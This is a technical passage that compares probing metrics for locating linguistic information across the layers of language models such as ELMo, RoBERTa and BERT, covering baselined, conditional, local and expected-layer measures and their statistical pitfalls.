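Garg also applied both metrics to Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on the moves of the board game Othello, in which players place discs and flip their opponent's. The probes predicted the state of each square, and the baseline was a summary of who placed a disc where, ignoring all flips. When the labels were black, white and empty, linear probes scored 76.8% on the baseline, 74.5% on layer 5 and 76.7% on both together. The baselined result is therefore −2.3 points and the conditional result −0.1, so the layer adds nothing that a linear probe can use. When the labels were "mine", "theirs" and "empty", relative to the player about to move, layer 6 scored 98.6% against a baseline of 80.8%, and both metrics gave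 a gain of about 18 points.

With black and white labels, Othello-GPT has a negative baselined score, as does Hewitt's invented representation. But Othello-GPT adds nothing to its baseline, while Hewitt's representation adds a quarter of the answers. Only a probe that takes both the baseline and the representation as input can distinguish the two cases.

A higher layer of a language model may keep the information in layer 0 but make some of it harder to read, so Garg's description of the remainder as information that the baseline carries and the representation has discarded is too strong. If a probe could be any function, and if the word could be recovered exactly from its vector at a higher layer, layer 0 would add nothing, the remainder would be zero, and the two metrics would agree. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* assumes that each of BERT's contextual vectors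 identifies its sentence, which is why it could define its target as a conditional mutual information and estimate it by plain subtraction. Hewitt and colleagues point out that this method is the same as baselined probing. Under the paper's assumption, a gap between GBP and GCP arises only because real probes are limited.

### Does conditioning isolate what the baseline lacks?

Hewitt and colleagues describe their aim as measuring "information that is contained in the representation but not in the baseline". A small example shows that conditional probing measures something slightly different. Take the two fair coins from the earlier example, but let the baseline *B* hold one result and the representation *R* the other, each recorded as 0 or 1. The property *Y* is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, a function known as exclusive or (xor). In bits:

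| Probe family | H(Y given B) | H(Y given R) | H(Y given both) | Baselined | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All functions | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Linear | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Neither coin alone helps predict *Y*, so the baselined score is 0 for every probe family. Both coins together determine *Y*, so the conditional score with unrestricted probes is one bit. This bit isn't contained in the representation, which is a coin toss independent of *Y*, and is available only to a predictor that has both coins.

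The conditional score is 0 with linear probes, because a linear probe given both coins still does no better than blind guessing, as in the earlier example.

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, provide terms for what is happening here. They divide the information that two sources have about a variable into four parts. Some of it is redundant, meaning that either source provides it. Each source can also have unique information that the other lacks. The rest is synergistic, which means that it is available only from the two sources together, and xor is their standard example. For a baseline and a representation:

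I(Y; B) = redundant + unique to B

I(Y; R) = redundant + unique to R

I(Y; B, R) = redundant + unique to B + unique to R + synergistic

With unrestricted probes, the two metrics and the remainder follow by subtraction:

baselined = unique to R − unique to B

conditional = unique to R + synergistic

remainder = unique to B + synergistic

*Computing the Unique Information* (Banerjee, Rauh and Montúfar, 2017) states the second of these as a general property of conditional mutual information. The information unique to *R* best fits the phrase "in the representation but not in the baseline", and neither metric isolates it. Since none of the parts can be negative, the unique information is at least the baselined score and at most the conditional score. Reporting both scores therefore gives a range for it, which is narrow when the remainder is small.

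Measuring the unique part directly is difficult because researchers don't agree on how to define it. For each outcome of *Y*, Williams and Beer took the smaller of the two amounts of information that the sources provide, and they defined redundancy as the average of these minimums. Critics objected that this overestimates redundancy. If *Y* consists of two independent results and each source holds one of them, unique information is zero under their measure, even though each source has a result that the other lacks.

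Banerjee and colleagues prefer a 2014 definition, in which unique information is the lowest conditional mutual information among all joint distributions where *Y* has the same relationship with *B* alone and with *R* alone as in the real one. In the xor example, three independent coins have the same pairwise relationships and a conditional mutual information of 0, so the unique information is 0 and the whole bit is synergistic. Banerjee and colleagues' algorithm is for variables with a finite number of values, so it doesn't directly apply to a layer's continuous vectors. The definition also assumes an unrestricted predictor.

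Linear probes rule out the synergy in xor, but not all synergy. Suppose that *Y* and *B* are independent fair coins, again recorded as 0 or 1, and that *R* is their sum. A sum of 0 or 2 determines *Y*, but a sum of 1, which occurs half the time, gives no information about it. A linear probe on *R* can therefore get 0.5 bits, and a probe on *B* gets none. A linear probe on both can subtract *B* from *R* and recover *Y* exactly. The baselined score is 0.5 bits and the conditional score is 1 bit, even though the baseline has no information about *Y* on its own and only helps the probe remove interference from *R*.

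This case is relevant to transformers because each layer adds its output to the vector it receives. RoBERTa also rescales the result, but a higher layer's vector still includes a contribution from layer 0. A linear probe with access to layer 0 might partly subtract that contribution and so read the rest of the vector more easily. If so, part of a high layer's conditional score comes from this subtraction, and the remainder overstates how much word information has become hard to read.

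### Gains from information the baseline already has

Conversely, a conditional score can be positive even when the representation contains no information beyond the baseline. *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* (Liang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) proves this with an example. The baseline *B* is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, the representation is *R* = B², and *Y* is more likely to be 1 when *B* is −1 or 1 than when it is 0. Since *R* is a function of *B*, its mutual information with *Y* given *B* is zero. But a linear probe on *B* alone can't treat −1 and 1 alike while treating 0 differently, so the best it can do is ignore *B*. Adding *R* lets the probe make this distinction and gives a gain of about 0.037 bits, however much data there is.

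Something similar could happen between the layers of a language model. The vector at layer 0 identifies the word, but a linear probe can't attach an arbitrary tag to each of tens of thousands of words. A later layer could transform that vector so that the word's most frequent tag is easier to read, without using any context, and this would raise GCP. So it is safer to describe GCP as what a probe gains from a layer beyond what it can extract from layer 0, and not as the contribution of context.

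Training can also produce false gains. Liang and colleagues tested whether certain internal signals in vision transformers, which classify images, help predict when the model's answer is correct. Their baseline was the model's output, or in the simplest case only its confidence. To measure false positives, they replaced the labels with ones generated from the confidence alone, so that the internal signals had nothing to add. With the confidence-only baseline, probes with a hidden layer showed a gain in 308 of 600 tests, while linear probes showed none.

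The false gains arose because the software kept the version of each larger probe with the best validation accuracy, while the comparison used log loss. On average, this stopped the baseline probe at pass 18 through the data, when its log loss was still well above what it could reach, and stopped the probe with extra inputs later. Even random noise as the extra input produced false gains. When Liang and colleagues selected probes by log loss instead, all the false gains in this comparison disappeared, including those with the three richer baselines. But the corrected comparison missed a real signal of about 0.007 bits in all 40 trials. Each trial used 5,000 examples, and a larger test set might detect such a signal, but the result is a reason to be careful with differences of a few thousandths of a bit.

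### Conditional probing of ELMo

Hewitt and colleagues tried both metrics on five properties of English text: part-of-speech tags from a coarse set of 17, part-of-speech tags from a finer set specific to English, dependency labels, named entities and the sentiment of film reviews. All but sentiment used OntoNotes, which has no dependency labels, so they used a converter to generate them from its phrase-structure annotation. The probes were linear, and for sentiment they averaged the vectors of all the words in a sentence before applying the probe.

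They began with the question that Hewitt and Liang had left open, whether ELMo's first contextual layer beats its second on part of speech only because word identity is easier to read there. The results in bits of V-information were:

| Property | Baselined, layer 1 | Baselined, layer 2 | Conditional, layer 1 | Conditional, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, coarse | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
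| Part of speech, fine | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Dependency labels | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

For coarse part of speech, layer 1's lead over layer 2 shrinks from 0.04 bits to 0.02 when the probe also receives layer 0. This is because layer 0 adds 0.02 bits to layer 1 but 0.04 bits to layer 2, so layer 2 has made more of the word information hard to read. The lead falls from 0.18 to 0.13 bits for dependency labels and hardly changes for named entities and sentiment.

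Hewitt and Liang's suspicion was therefore about half right, since differences in access to word information explain roughly half of layer 1's lead on coarse part of speech. Layer 1 stays ahead after conditioning, whereas selectivity was much higher for layer 2, so the two corrections for word identity rank the two layers in opposite orders. The conditional result answers this question better because it measures how well a probe predicts the real tags once layer 0 has supplied the word's identity.

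The figures have only two decimal places, so "half" is approximate, and the true fraction could be anywhere from about a fifth to nearly all of the original lead. The sentiment row also contains some error, since layer 1's conditional score is 0.01 bits below its baselined score, which is impossible in theory.

### Conditional probing of RoBERTa

RoBERTa's greater depth gives the two metrics more room to disagree. The next table gives the scores for coarse part of speech in bits, calculated from the V-entropies that Hewitt and colleagues report, with 0.336 bits for layer 0:

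| Layer | Baselined | Conditional | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.191 | 0.195 | 0.004 |
| 2 | 0.217 | 0.221 | 0.004 |
| 4 | 0.219 | 0.227 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 0.215 | 0.227 | 0.012 |
| 8 | 0.207 | 0.228 | 0.021 |
| 10 | 0.198 | 0.226 | 0.028 |
| 11 | 0.182 | 0.225 | 0.043 |
| 12 | 0.175 | 0.220 | 0.045 |

The baselined score peaks at layer 4 and then falls by a fifth. The conditional score rises quickly over the first few layers, then stays within a range of about 0.003 bits from layer 3 to layer 11. The remainder grows to more than ten times its value at layer 1. Giving a linear probe layer 0 as well as layer 1 makes almost no difference, but adding layer 0 to layer 12 removes more than a quarter of the remaining V-entropy.

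The other properties behave differently. For each one, the next table gives the peak layer on both metrics, then how far each score falls between the baselined peak and layer 12:

| Property | Baselined peak | Conditional peak | Fall in baselined score | Fall in conditional score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, coarse | 4 | 8 | 0.044 | 0.007 |
| Part of speech, fine | 4 | 5, 8 and 9 | 0.050 | 0.006 |
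| Dependency labels | 4 | 4 | 0.119 | 0.089 |
| Named entities | 4, 5 and 6 | 5 | 0.024 | 0.021 |
| Sentiment | 7 | 7 | 0.121 | 0.112 |

(Where several layers tie, the falls for named entities start from layer 4.)

Supplying layer 0 makes up for about 85% of the decline for part of speech, a quarter for dependency labels, and about a tenth for named entities and sentiment. This is what one would expect, since a word's part of speech depends heavily on the word itself, and a layer that obscures word identity loses much of that information. A word's dependency label depends more on the rest of the sentence, which layer 0 can't supply. Sentiment probes already receive an average over the whole sentence, and layer 0 adds little to it, which suggests that the upper layers mostly lose sentiment information that individual words don't provide.

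When the properties are ordered by peak layer, the position of coarse part of speech depends on the metric. On the baselined metric, it shares the earliest peak with dependency labels, well before sentiment. On the conditional metric, it has the latest peak of all five properties, one layer after sentiment. Taking the peak layer as the place where a network handles a property would then imply that RoBERTa computes whether a review is positive before it computes which words are nouns.

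### Why the flat curve means more than its peak

The peak at layer 8 is too weak to support such a conclusion. Layer 8 has a joint V-entropy of 0.108 bits, and layers 4, 6, 7 and 9 have 0.109. Hewitt and colleagues estimated the V-entropy of layer 0 twice, once with a normal-sized probe and once with a double-sized probe that received no other layer. The two estimates should be equal in theory, but they differ by 0.001 bits for coarse part of speech and 0.004 for sentiment. Layer 8's lead is no larger than this error. Accuracy doesn't single out layer 8 either, because the joint probes reach 97.7% at every layer from 4 to 11, so all eight layers tie for the highest GCP. With the finer tags, three different layers tie for first place on V-entropy.

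Some other peaks are more secure. For dependency labels, layer 4 is best on both metrics and on accuracy, though its conditional lead over layer 8 is only 0.005 bits. For sentiment, layer 7 has a clearer conditional lead of 0.011 bits, but accuracy is highest at layers 5 and 6. Adding layer 0 to layer 7 lowered accuracy from 87.7% to 86.9%, a difference of about seven of the 872 test sentences. With so few sentences, the sentiment ranking is uncertain on any metric.

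The evidence that the part-of-speech curve is flat is much stronger than the evidence for its peak, because it doesn't depend on differences between neighbouring layers. Between layers 4 and 11, the V-entropy of a probe on the layer alone rises by 0.037 bits, while that of the joint probe rises by only 0.002. This is strong evidence that most of the decline in ordinary probing curves for part of speech comes from word information becoming harder to extract. The information a linear probe can gain beyond layer 0 remains available almost to the top of the network. Hewitt and colleagues' conclusion holds on this point, and it corrects the natural misreading of the raw scores as showing that RoBERTa's upper layers lose grammatical information.

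It is less clear what remains available. Hewitt describes the conditional results for ELMo as considering only the ambiguous cases in part of speech. These include more than the non-MFT cases, because a conditional score is an average over all words and context also helps when a word has its most frequent tag. In the earlier example, where "record" is a noun in 80% of its uses, the noun uses account for 0.26 of the 0.72 bits that context can add, or more than a third. In those uses, the probe's first choice is already correct but its confidence is too low. Kunz and Kuhlmann compared the two kinds of case directly in BERT models. They also found deeper peaks for GCP than for GBP, but concluded that non-MFT cases don't explain them.

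A flat curve also doesn't show which layers compute the useful context. RoBERTa could compute it in the first three layers and carry it upwards unchanged, or the later layers could keep replacing old information with new information of equal value. Both would produce the same curve, because GCP compares every layer with layer 0. Layer 1 already has 0.195 of the 0.228 bits found at the peak, and layer 8's score counts those bits again.

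## How can a layer be credited only with what it adds?

Researchers have to compare each of RoBERTa's later layers with the one just below it to find out whether it computes anything new about part of speech or only passes earlier results upwards. Kunz and Kuhlmann designed their local metrics for this comparison. They argue by analogy with a traditional language-processing pipeline, in which one program tags parts of speech, another works out the grammatical structure, and each adds its results to what it received. The tags are still there at the end of the pipeline, but the credit for tagging belongs to the program that added them.

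Global metrics can't locate a step in this sense, because they also credit a layer with information it received from the layers below. Kunz and Kuhlmann consider it unclear whether a ranking of tasks should depend on where the network adds most information or on where most of it is accessible, and they recommend using global metrics alongside metrics that measure what each layer adds.

The analogy holds only as far as a network resembles a pipeline. De Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, probed a Dutch BERT model and a multilingual one. Even within part-of-speech tagging, they found information spread over different parts of the network, with different layers specialising in different things. They suggest that combining layers may be more useful than choosing the single best one. Local metrics can describe this spread because they score each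 layer separately, but a study that reports only the layer with the largest gain leaves it out.

### The four local metrics

Local baselined probing (LBP) subtracts the accuracy of a probe on the previous layer:

LBPᵢ = Acc(layer i) − Acc(layer i−1)

Local conditional probing (LCP) gives the first probe both layers:

LCPᵢ = Acc([layer i; layer i−1]) − Acc(layer i−1)

The layer below layer 1 is layer 0, so at layer 1 the local metrics equal the global ones.

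The other two metrics turn these amounts into shares. For emergent information (EMI), Kunz and Kuhlmann first set any negative LCP score to zero, a step known as clipping, and then divide by the sum over all layers:

LCP′ᵢ = max(0, LCPᵢ)

EMIᵢ = LCP′ᵢ / Σₖ LCP′ₖ

EMI-BL uses the same two steps with LBP in place of LCP. For example, if a small network has accuracies of 80%, 88%, 90% and 89% at layers 0 to 3, its LBP scores are 8, 2 and −1 points. Clipping turns the −1 into 0, so the gains add up to 10 points and the EMI-BL shares are 80%, 20% and 0%. The shares always add up to 100%, whether context adds 20 points or only 2.

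Kunz and Kuhlmann measured how much the conditioning matters in BERT models for seven languages. EMI and EMI-BL differed by an average of 5.58 percentage points for part-of-speech tasks and 3.93 points for tasks about the position of a word's grammatical head. The tasks they wanted to compare differed by much more, an average of 16.93 and 11.14 points respectively. They conclude that the simpler EMI-BL would be a justifiable substitute here, although they prefer conditioning on theoretical grounds. But the effect of conditioning is about a third as large as the differences between tasks, so it could easily change the result for more similar tasks, as they acknowledge.

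### Gains and losses between neighbouring layers

LBP is the slope of the ordinary accuracy curve. When the scores are added up, every accuracy except the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so cancels out:

LBP₁ + LBP₂ + … + LBP₁₂ = Acc(layer 12) − Acc(layer 0) = GBP₁₂

A reader could therefore get all the information in LBP from a plot of raw accuracy. Kunz and Kuhlmann accept this, but say that in practice people look at the top of the curve and ignore its slope.

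LCP does add something, because it requires a probe on two neighbouring layers together. It differs from LBP by:

LCPᵢ − LBPᵢ = Acc([layer i; layer i−1]) − Acc(layer i)

The right-hand side is the local version of the remainder between GCP and GBP. It measures what the lower layer offered and the upper layer no longer does, so it can be called the loss at layer i. Rearranging gives:

LBPᵢ = LCPᵢ − lossᵢ

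Suppose that probes on layers 5 and 6 both reach 80% accuracy, but the layer 6 probe gets 5% of the words right that the layer 5 probe gets wrong, and gets another 5% wrong that the layer 5 probe gets right. A probe on both layers can reach 85%. LBP at layer 6 is then 0, while LCP is 5 points and the loss of information from layer 5 is also 5 points. Kunz and Kuhlmann warn that EMI-BL may underestimate gains in this way, because a layer can "forget" information and replace it with something new.

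By the same identity, if no LCP score is negative, the total in EMI, which is the sum of the gains over all layers, equals GBP₁₂ plus all the losses along the way. EMI is therefore a layer's share of everything the network gained at any point, including information that a probe can no longer read at the last layer. Kunz and Kuhlmann accurately describe it as a layer's contribution to the overall emergent information, but this can be very different from the layer's contribution to the last layer's score.

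Synergy between the two layers can distort these scores, as it can in the comparison with layer 0. It raises the gain and the loss by the same amount, so a layer can appear to add and lose more information than it does.

LCP could show why RoBERTa's conditional curve is flat. In the upper layers, it should be close to zero if they only pass information on, but stay positive if they keep replacing old information with about as much new information. Hewitt and colleagues paired each layer only with layer 0, so their results give LCP only for layer 1. In most of the BERT models that Kunz and Kuhlmann tested, LCP for part of speech was highest in the first layer or two and then fell towards zero, which makes it more likely that RoBERTa's upper layers also just pass information on.

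### New context or easier reading?

Like a positive GCP score, a positive local score can come from new context or from old information that the layer has made easier to read. Kunz and Kuhlmann allow for both when they write that most information "either emerges or becomes accessible" in the early layers.

The structure of a transformer layer helps to separate the two. In the decoder-only models that most chatbots use, as *Exploring Multilingual Probing in Large Language Models* (2024) describes, each token has a vector called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. A layer has two parts. The attention part collects information from other tokens, and the feed-forward part then processes each token separately. If *h* is a token's vector at the start of a layer, and normalisation is left out, the steps are:

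u = h + attention(h, vectors of other tokens)

h_new = u + feed-forward(u)

The feed-forward part takes only *u* as input, so by the data processing inequality it can't increase the mutual information between that token's vector and the property. Any gain between *u* and *h_new* must therefore come from making existing information easier to read. A gain between *h* and *u* could come from that or from new context. Probing *u* as well as the end of each layer would separate some of the gain due to easier reading from the gain due to new context, but the local metrics combine the two because they compare only whole layers.

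Some evidence suggests that higher layers keep adding context. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) estimated the entropy of the vectors at each layer as the number of preceding tokens grew. At every layer the entropy rose and then levelled off, but in deeper layers it levelled off later and at a higher value. The paper interprets this as each layer adding contextual information, with lower layers limited to a shorter stretch of text. But this entropy reflects all variation in the vectors, most of which may be unrelated to part of speech or any other property under study, so a layer can take in a lot of context and still have an LCP of zero.

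The additions in these formulas also support LCP, though Kunz and Kuhlmann do not make this argument. The upper layer's vector is the lower layer's vector plus an update, so a linear probe given both vectors can subtract one from the other to obtain the update. Giving a probe layers i and i−1 is therefore equivalent to giving it layer i−1 and layer i's update. LCP measures how much the update helps a probe that already has the vector it was added to, which is close to the ordinary meaning of what a layer adds. The argument also works for neural probes with a trainable first layer. It is only approximate for BERT and RoBERTa, which rescale the vector after each addition.

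### The expected layer

Measuring increments was not new in 2022. In 2019, Ian Tenney, Dipanjan Das and Ellie Pavlick had introduced a metric called the expected layer to study where BERT handles different tasks. Their probe for layer *l* receives a weighted average of all layers up to that one:

m⁽ˡ⁾ = γ (w₀h₀ + w₁h₁ + … + wₗhₗ)

Here h₀ to hₗ are the token's vectors at each layer. The weights w₀ to wₗ are positive and add up to 1, and training adjusts them, together with the scaling factor γ, along with the rest of the probe. If P⁽ˡ⁾ is this probe, the gain from including layer *l* is:

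Δ⁽ˡ⁾ = Score(P⁽ˡ⁾) − Score(P⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾)

The expected layer is the average layer index, weighted by these gains:

E[l] = Σ l × Δ⁽ˡ⁾ / Σ Δ⁽ˡ⁾

Suppose the score is 60 with layer 0 alone, 80 with layers 0 and 1, 90 with layers 0 to 2, and 90 with layers 0 to 3. Layers 1, 2 and 3 then add 20, 10 and 0, and the expected layer is (1 × 20 + 2 × 10) / 30 = 1.33.

Tenney and colleagues reported that BERT handled tasks in the order of a traditional pipeline: parts of speech, then parsing, named entities, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). They found that BERT often departed from this order on individual sentences, revising an early analysis of a word after higher layers resolved an ambiguity.

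Kunz and Kuhlmann cite this work for its pipeline hypothesis, yet they write that earlier studies looked exclusively at the point of highest overall information. The expected layer is an exception, since it depends only on increments. They did add a comparison with the previous layer alone, the option of conditioning on that layer, and a share for every layer, where the expected layer gives only one number. That single number can be misleading. If a network gained half its information about a task at layer 1 and half at layer 11, the expected layer would be 6, where it gained none.

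Unlike the local metrics, a mixture of all the lower layers keeps information available to the probe once it has been found. Training can push the weight on the newest layer close to zero, so in theory adding a layer can't make the best log loss worse. *Derivational Probing* (2025), a study of syntax that uses the expected layer, attributes the lack of the usual late decline in its curves to this mixing. The mixture is still less informative than the layers side by side, because adding vectors can make it harder to separate what each one contained.

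### How the test examples change the order of tasks

A different problem affects every metric based on gains. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, repeated the expected-layer experiment on BERT-base with seven tasks. They confirmed the earlier measurements but disputed the interpretation, arguing that some examples of a task need a longer stretch of text than others, and that this may determine the layer as much as the nature of the task does. They defined an example's context length as the distance from the first to the last word of the spans the probe must label. For a dependency, this is roughly the distance between the two words it connects, and for a named entity it is the length of the name.

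For four of the tasks, including dependency labelling and coreference, the expected layer rose as the examples included longer contexts. Within every range of context length, such as 3 to 5 words, dependencies had a lower expected layer than named entities. But dependencies would have the higher expected layer if all the dependencies in a test set spanned at least nine words and all the names spanned 3 to 5.

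This is an instance of Simpson's paradox, where a pattern that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined in different proportions. In an invented example, task A has an expected layer of 2 for short examples and 5 for long ones, while task B has 3 and 6. B comes later than A at either length, but a test set with only long examples of A and only short examples of B would put A at layer 5 and B at layer 3.

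To remove this effect, Slobodkin and colleagues imposed the same distribution of context lengths on both tasks in a pair. For one pair, this made the difference between the two tasks' expected layers more than 50 times larger, a change of 1.24 layers. For another, it reduced the difference by 86%, or 0.73 layers, and in some cases it reversed the order of the tasks. When they allowed each task any distribution of lengths, they found 196 possible rankings of the seven tasks.

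That number is less damaging than it sounds, because the data still rule out 96% of the 5,040 possible orders of the seven tasks, whatever the context lengths. Some differences, such as the one between semantic roles and coreference, hold for any choice of examples. But the finding undermines the claim that BERT's layers follow a pipeline because some tasks are inherently more abstract than others. It also applies to EMI, since LBP and LCP are averages over the words in a test set, and different words can give different shares.

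### Where RoBERTa's gains fall

The V-entropies that Hewitt and colleagues report for single layers of RoBERTa are enough to calculate EMI-BL, although they did not do so themselves. In bits, LBP is the fall in V-entropy from one layer to the next. For coarse part of speech, V-entropy falls by 0.191 bits at layer 1, 0.026 at layer 2, and 0.001 each at layers 3 and 4, and then it rises at every later layer. The positive gains add up to 0.219 bits, so layer 1's share is 0.191 / 0.219, or 87%. Multiplying each layer's index by its share and adding up the results gives an average layer of 1.1. The same calculation for the other properties gives:

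| Property | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layers 3–4 | Layers 5–12 | Average layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, coarse | 87% | 12% | 1% | 0% | 1.1 |
| Named entities | 77% | 12% | 9% | 1% | 1.4 |
| Dependency labels | 75% | 18% | 6% | 1% | 1.4 |
| Sentiment | 0% | 8% | 46% | 45% | 4.3 |

(Rounding keeps two of the rows from adding up to exactly 100%.)

The baselined peaks for these properties were much later, between layers 4 and 7, though sentiment still came last. For the three properties of individual words, at least three quarters of the gain comes at the first layer with access to context, and the peak only marks where the last small improvements end. Sentiment's largest gains, 0.056 bits each, instead come at layers 3 and 5.

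Sentiment's share of 0% at layer 1 depends on the metric. V-entropy rises there by 0.002 bits, and clipping sets this negative gain to zero. Accuracy, however, improves from 80.8% to 81.5%, and a calculation based on it gives 10% of the total to layer 1. Conditioning also changes the result. The probes on layers 0 and 1 together give LCP directly for layer 1, with a gain for sentiment of 0.010 bits and a loss of 0.012. These amounts are small for a test set of 872 sentences, so it is safe to conclude that layer 1 adds little about sentiment, and possibly nothing. It clearly adds a lot about dependency labels, where the gain is 0.705 bits and the loss is 0.064.

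A large share at layer 1 doesn't prove that training taught the layer anything. In Zhang and Bowman's experiments with LSTMs, the first contextual layer of an untrained network improved part-of-speech accuracy over layer 0 by about half as much as the best trained network did. The proportion may differ for RoBERTa, which has a different architecture, but its first-layer shares would be easier to interpret alongside those of an untrained copy.

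Gains do not always come so early. *How Much is Left?* (2026) trained linear probes on Qwen3-4B, an open model, to predict how many more tokens it would write while solving school mathematics problems. The average error was high in the early layers, fell mostly in the middle third of the network, and then levelled off at around 80 tokens. The steep part of such a curve is easy to locate, but the choice of best single layer depends on tiny differences within the flat part. A probe on all layers together had a lower error than a probe on any one of them, so no single layer gives a linear probe all the information it can use. The paper warns that its sweep covers only one model and that other work found the most informative layers elsewhere.

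### Losses that the shares hide

EMI and EMI-BL record only gains, which Kunz and Kuhlmann list as a limitation. In RoBERTa, the losses between layers add up to 20% of the gains for part of speech, 12% for named entities, 15% for dependency labels and 67% for sentiment. The table of shares doesn't show that, by the last layer, a linear probe has lost access to two thirds of what it had gained about sentiment.

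The average does not work if the losses are left in. Without clipping, the expected-layer formula gives an average layer of −1.0 for part of speech and −8.8 for sentiment on these single-layer scores. Late losses have large layer numbers and negative weights, so they pull the average below zero. Tenney and colleagues avoided most of this problem by mixing the layers, and Kunz and Kuhlmann avoided it by clipping.

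Kunz and Kuhlmann propose applying the local metrics in the opposite direction, from the top layer down, to measure losses. For LBP, this only reverses the sign. For LCP, it compares a probe on both layers with a probe on the upper one, which gives the loss defined above. LCP already requires all of these probes except the one on the last layer alone, so a study can report losses next to gains by training just that additional probe.

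### Gains counted more than once

If accuracy at layers 0 to 3 is 70%, 80%, 70% and 80%, the network gains 10 points overall. But LBP is +10 at layer 1, −10 at layer 2 and +10 at layer 3, so once the negative value is clipped to zero, the gains add up to 20 points. Layers 1 and 3 each get half the credit, even if layer 3 only restores what layer 1 had already added.

Conditioning layer 3 on the previous layer doesn't help, because the information was unreadable in layer 2. Conditioning on all the lower layers at once solves this. A probe on layers 0 to 2 could already reach 80% by using layer 1, so layer 3 would add nothing. The expected layer comes close to this. If its mixed probes scored 70%, 80%, 80% and 80%, it would be 1, whereas the average based on EMI-BL shares would be 2. For a thirteen-layer model with 768 numbers per vector, joining all the layers end to end would give the probe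 9,984 numbers per word, and a probe of that size can easily overfit. Mixing the layers adds only one weight per layer.

Kunz and Kuhlmann worry that information could "skip" layers through residual connections, which carry a token's vector past the attention and feed-forward parts of a layer, and that this could make the scores oscillate. But a residual connection bypasses only the computation inside a layer, and what it carries still goes into the vector that the probe reads at the end of that layer. Any information about a sentence in layer 3's vectors must therefore have passed through layer 2's vectors. For a score to fall at layer 2 and recover at layer 3, layer 2 must hold the information either in a form that the probe can't read or in the vectors of other tokens, from which attention later retrieves it. Both are possible, but carrying a vector forward unchanged does not cause either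 of them.

The effect is small in RoBERTa. For dependency labels, V-entropy rises from layer 4 to layer 6 and then recovers by 0.012 bits over the next two layers, which is 1.4% of all the gains. For part of speech, there is no recovery.

The effect is much larger for a property that is easiest to read at layer 0. When Li and Subramani used a linear probe to identify base forms in Qwen2.5-1.5B, its accuracy fell from each of the five depths in the earlier table to the next, except for a 4.4-point rise between the halfway and three-quarter marks. If those depths were neighbouring layers, that rise would be the only positive gain, and EMI-BL would assign 100% of the emergent information to a layer where the probe does 19 points worse than at layer 0. The shares don't show how small the total gain was, which is a good reason to publish the amounts as well.

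The cause of that partial recovery is unknown. Li and Subramani also found that in the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, a handful of directions account for 90% or even 95% of the variation among the vectors. Near the top, the variation spreads across more directions again. In theory, this shouldn't affect the V-information available to a linear probe, which can use large weights to magnify small differences. But training may not find those weights, so a local metric could show a loss and then a gain when only the scale of the numbers has changed.

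### Noise that counts as a gain

Clipping also introduces a bias. Suppose a layer adds nothing, and the error in its estimated score follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. Without clipping, positive and negative errors balance out over many experiments. With clipping, the negative errors become zero and the positive ones stay, so the expected score is:

E[max(0, error)] = σ / √(2π) ≈ 0.4σ

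Each layer with no real gain therefore contributes about 0.4 standard deviations to the total on average.

This matters most for tasks with small gains. For example, two tasks on a twelve-layer model might both make their entire gain at layer 1, one gaining 10 points and the other 1 point. If σ is 0.2 points for both, the other eleven layers together add about 0.9 points of noise to each task's total. For the first task, layer 1's share falls from 100% to about 92%, and the average layer rises from 1 to about 1.5. For the second, the share falls to about 53% and the average layer rises to about 3.8. A researcher comparing the two might well conclude that the model handles the second task later, although the tasks differ only in the size of their gains.

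This bias can affect the comparison between cases with the most frequent tag and other cases, because a probe on layer 0 already predicts most frequent tags well and, as Kunz and Kuhlmann note, the gains for them are generally smaller. Kunz and Kuhlmann averaged accuracy over ten random seeds, which reduces the noise from training the probes but not the error from using one particular sample of sentences.

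Whether clipping removes a real loss depends on the metric. When LCP is measured in log loss, its true value can't be negative, by Hewitt and colleagues' proof for conditional V-information, so a negative estimate is always an error. A negative LBP score may be a real loss. When LCP is measured in accuracy, a negative score isn't necessarily an error, because the proof doesn't cover the accuracy of probes trained to minimise log loss.

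## Do the metrics put tasks and models in the same order?

Kunz and Kuhlmann tested their metrics on seven BERT models, each with twelve contextual layers and trained on a single language: Czech, English, Finnish, German, Hebrew, Swedish or Turkish. For each language, they trained the probes on 1,000 random sentences from a treebank, a corpus with grammatical annotation. Each probe was a neural network with one hidden layer of 64 units. They averaged each probe's accuracy over ten random seeds.

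Kunz and Kuhlmann chose two pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair have the same form, but one should need more context than the other. In the first pair, a probe predicts the part of speech of every word, and they score it separately on MFT and non-MFT cases. They expected models to learn non-MFT cases in deeper layers. Hewitt and colleagues had suggested something similar to explain why conditional scores peak later than baselined ones.

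The second pair concerns syntax trees, in which nearly every word depends on another word, its parent. In "She ate ripe apples", the parent of "ripe" is "apples", and its grandparent is "ate", the parent of "apples". The probe predicts how many places to the left or right of a word its parent or grandparent is. For "ripe", the parent is one place to the right and the grandparent one place to the left. Kunz and Kuhlmann left out distances of more than 15 words. They expected models to learn grandparents in deeper layers than parents, as earlier work on recurrent networks had found.

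Comparing tasks requires reducing each task's twelve scores to one. The first rule uses the peak layer, and the task with the deeper peak ranks later. The second rule uses the share of emergent information (EMI) in layer 1, layers 1 and 2, or layers 1 to 3, and the task with the smaller early share ranks later.

### The order of the tasks

These are the peak layers, averaged over the seven models:

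| Metric | MFT | Non-MFT | Parent | Grandparent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBP | 3.6 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 6.7 |
| GCP | 7.3 | 7.6 | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| LBP | 2.3 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| LCP | 2.1 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

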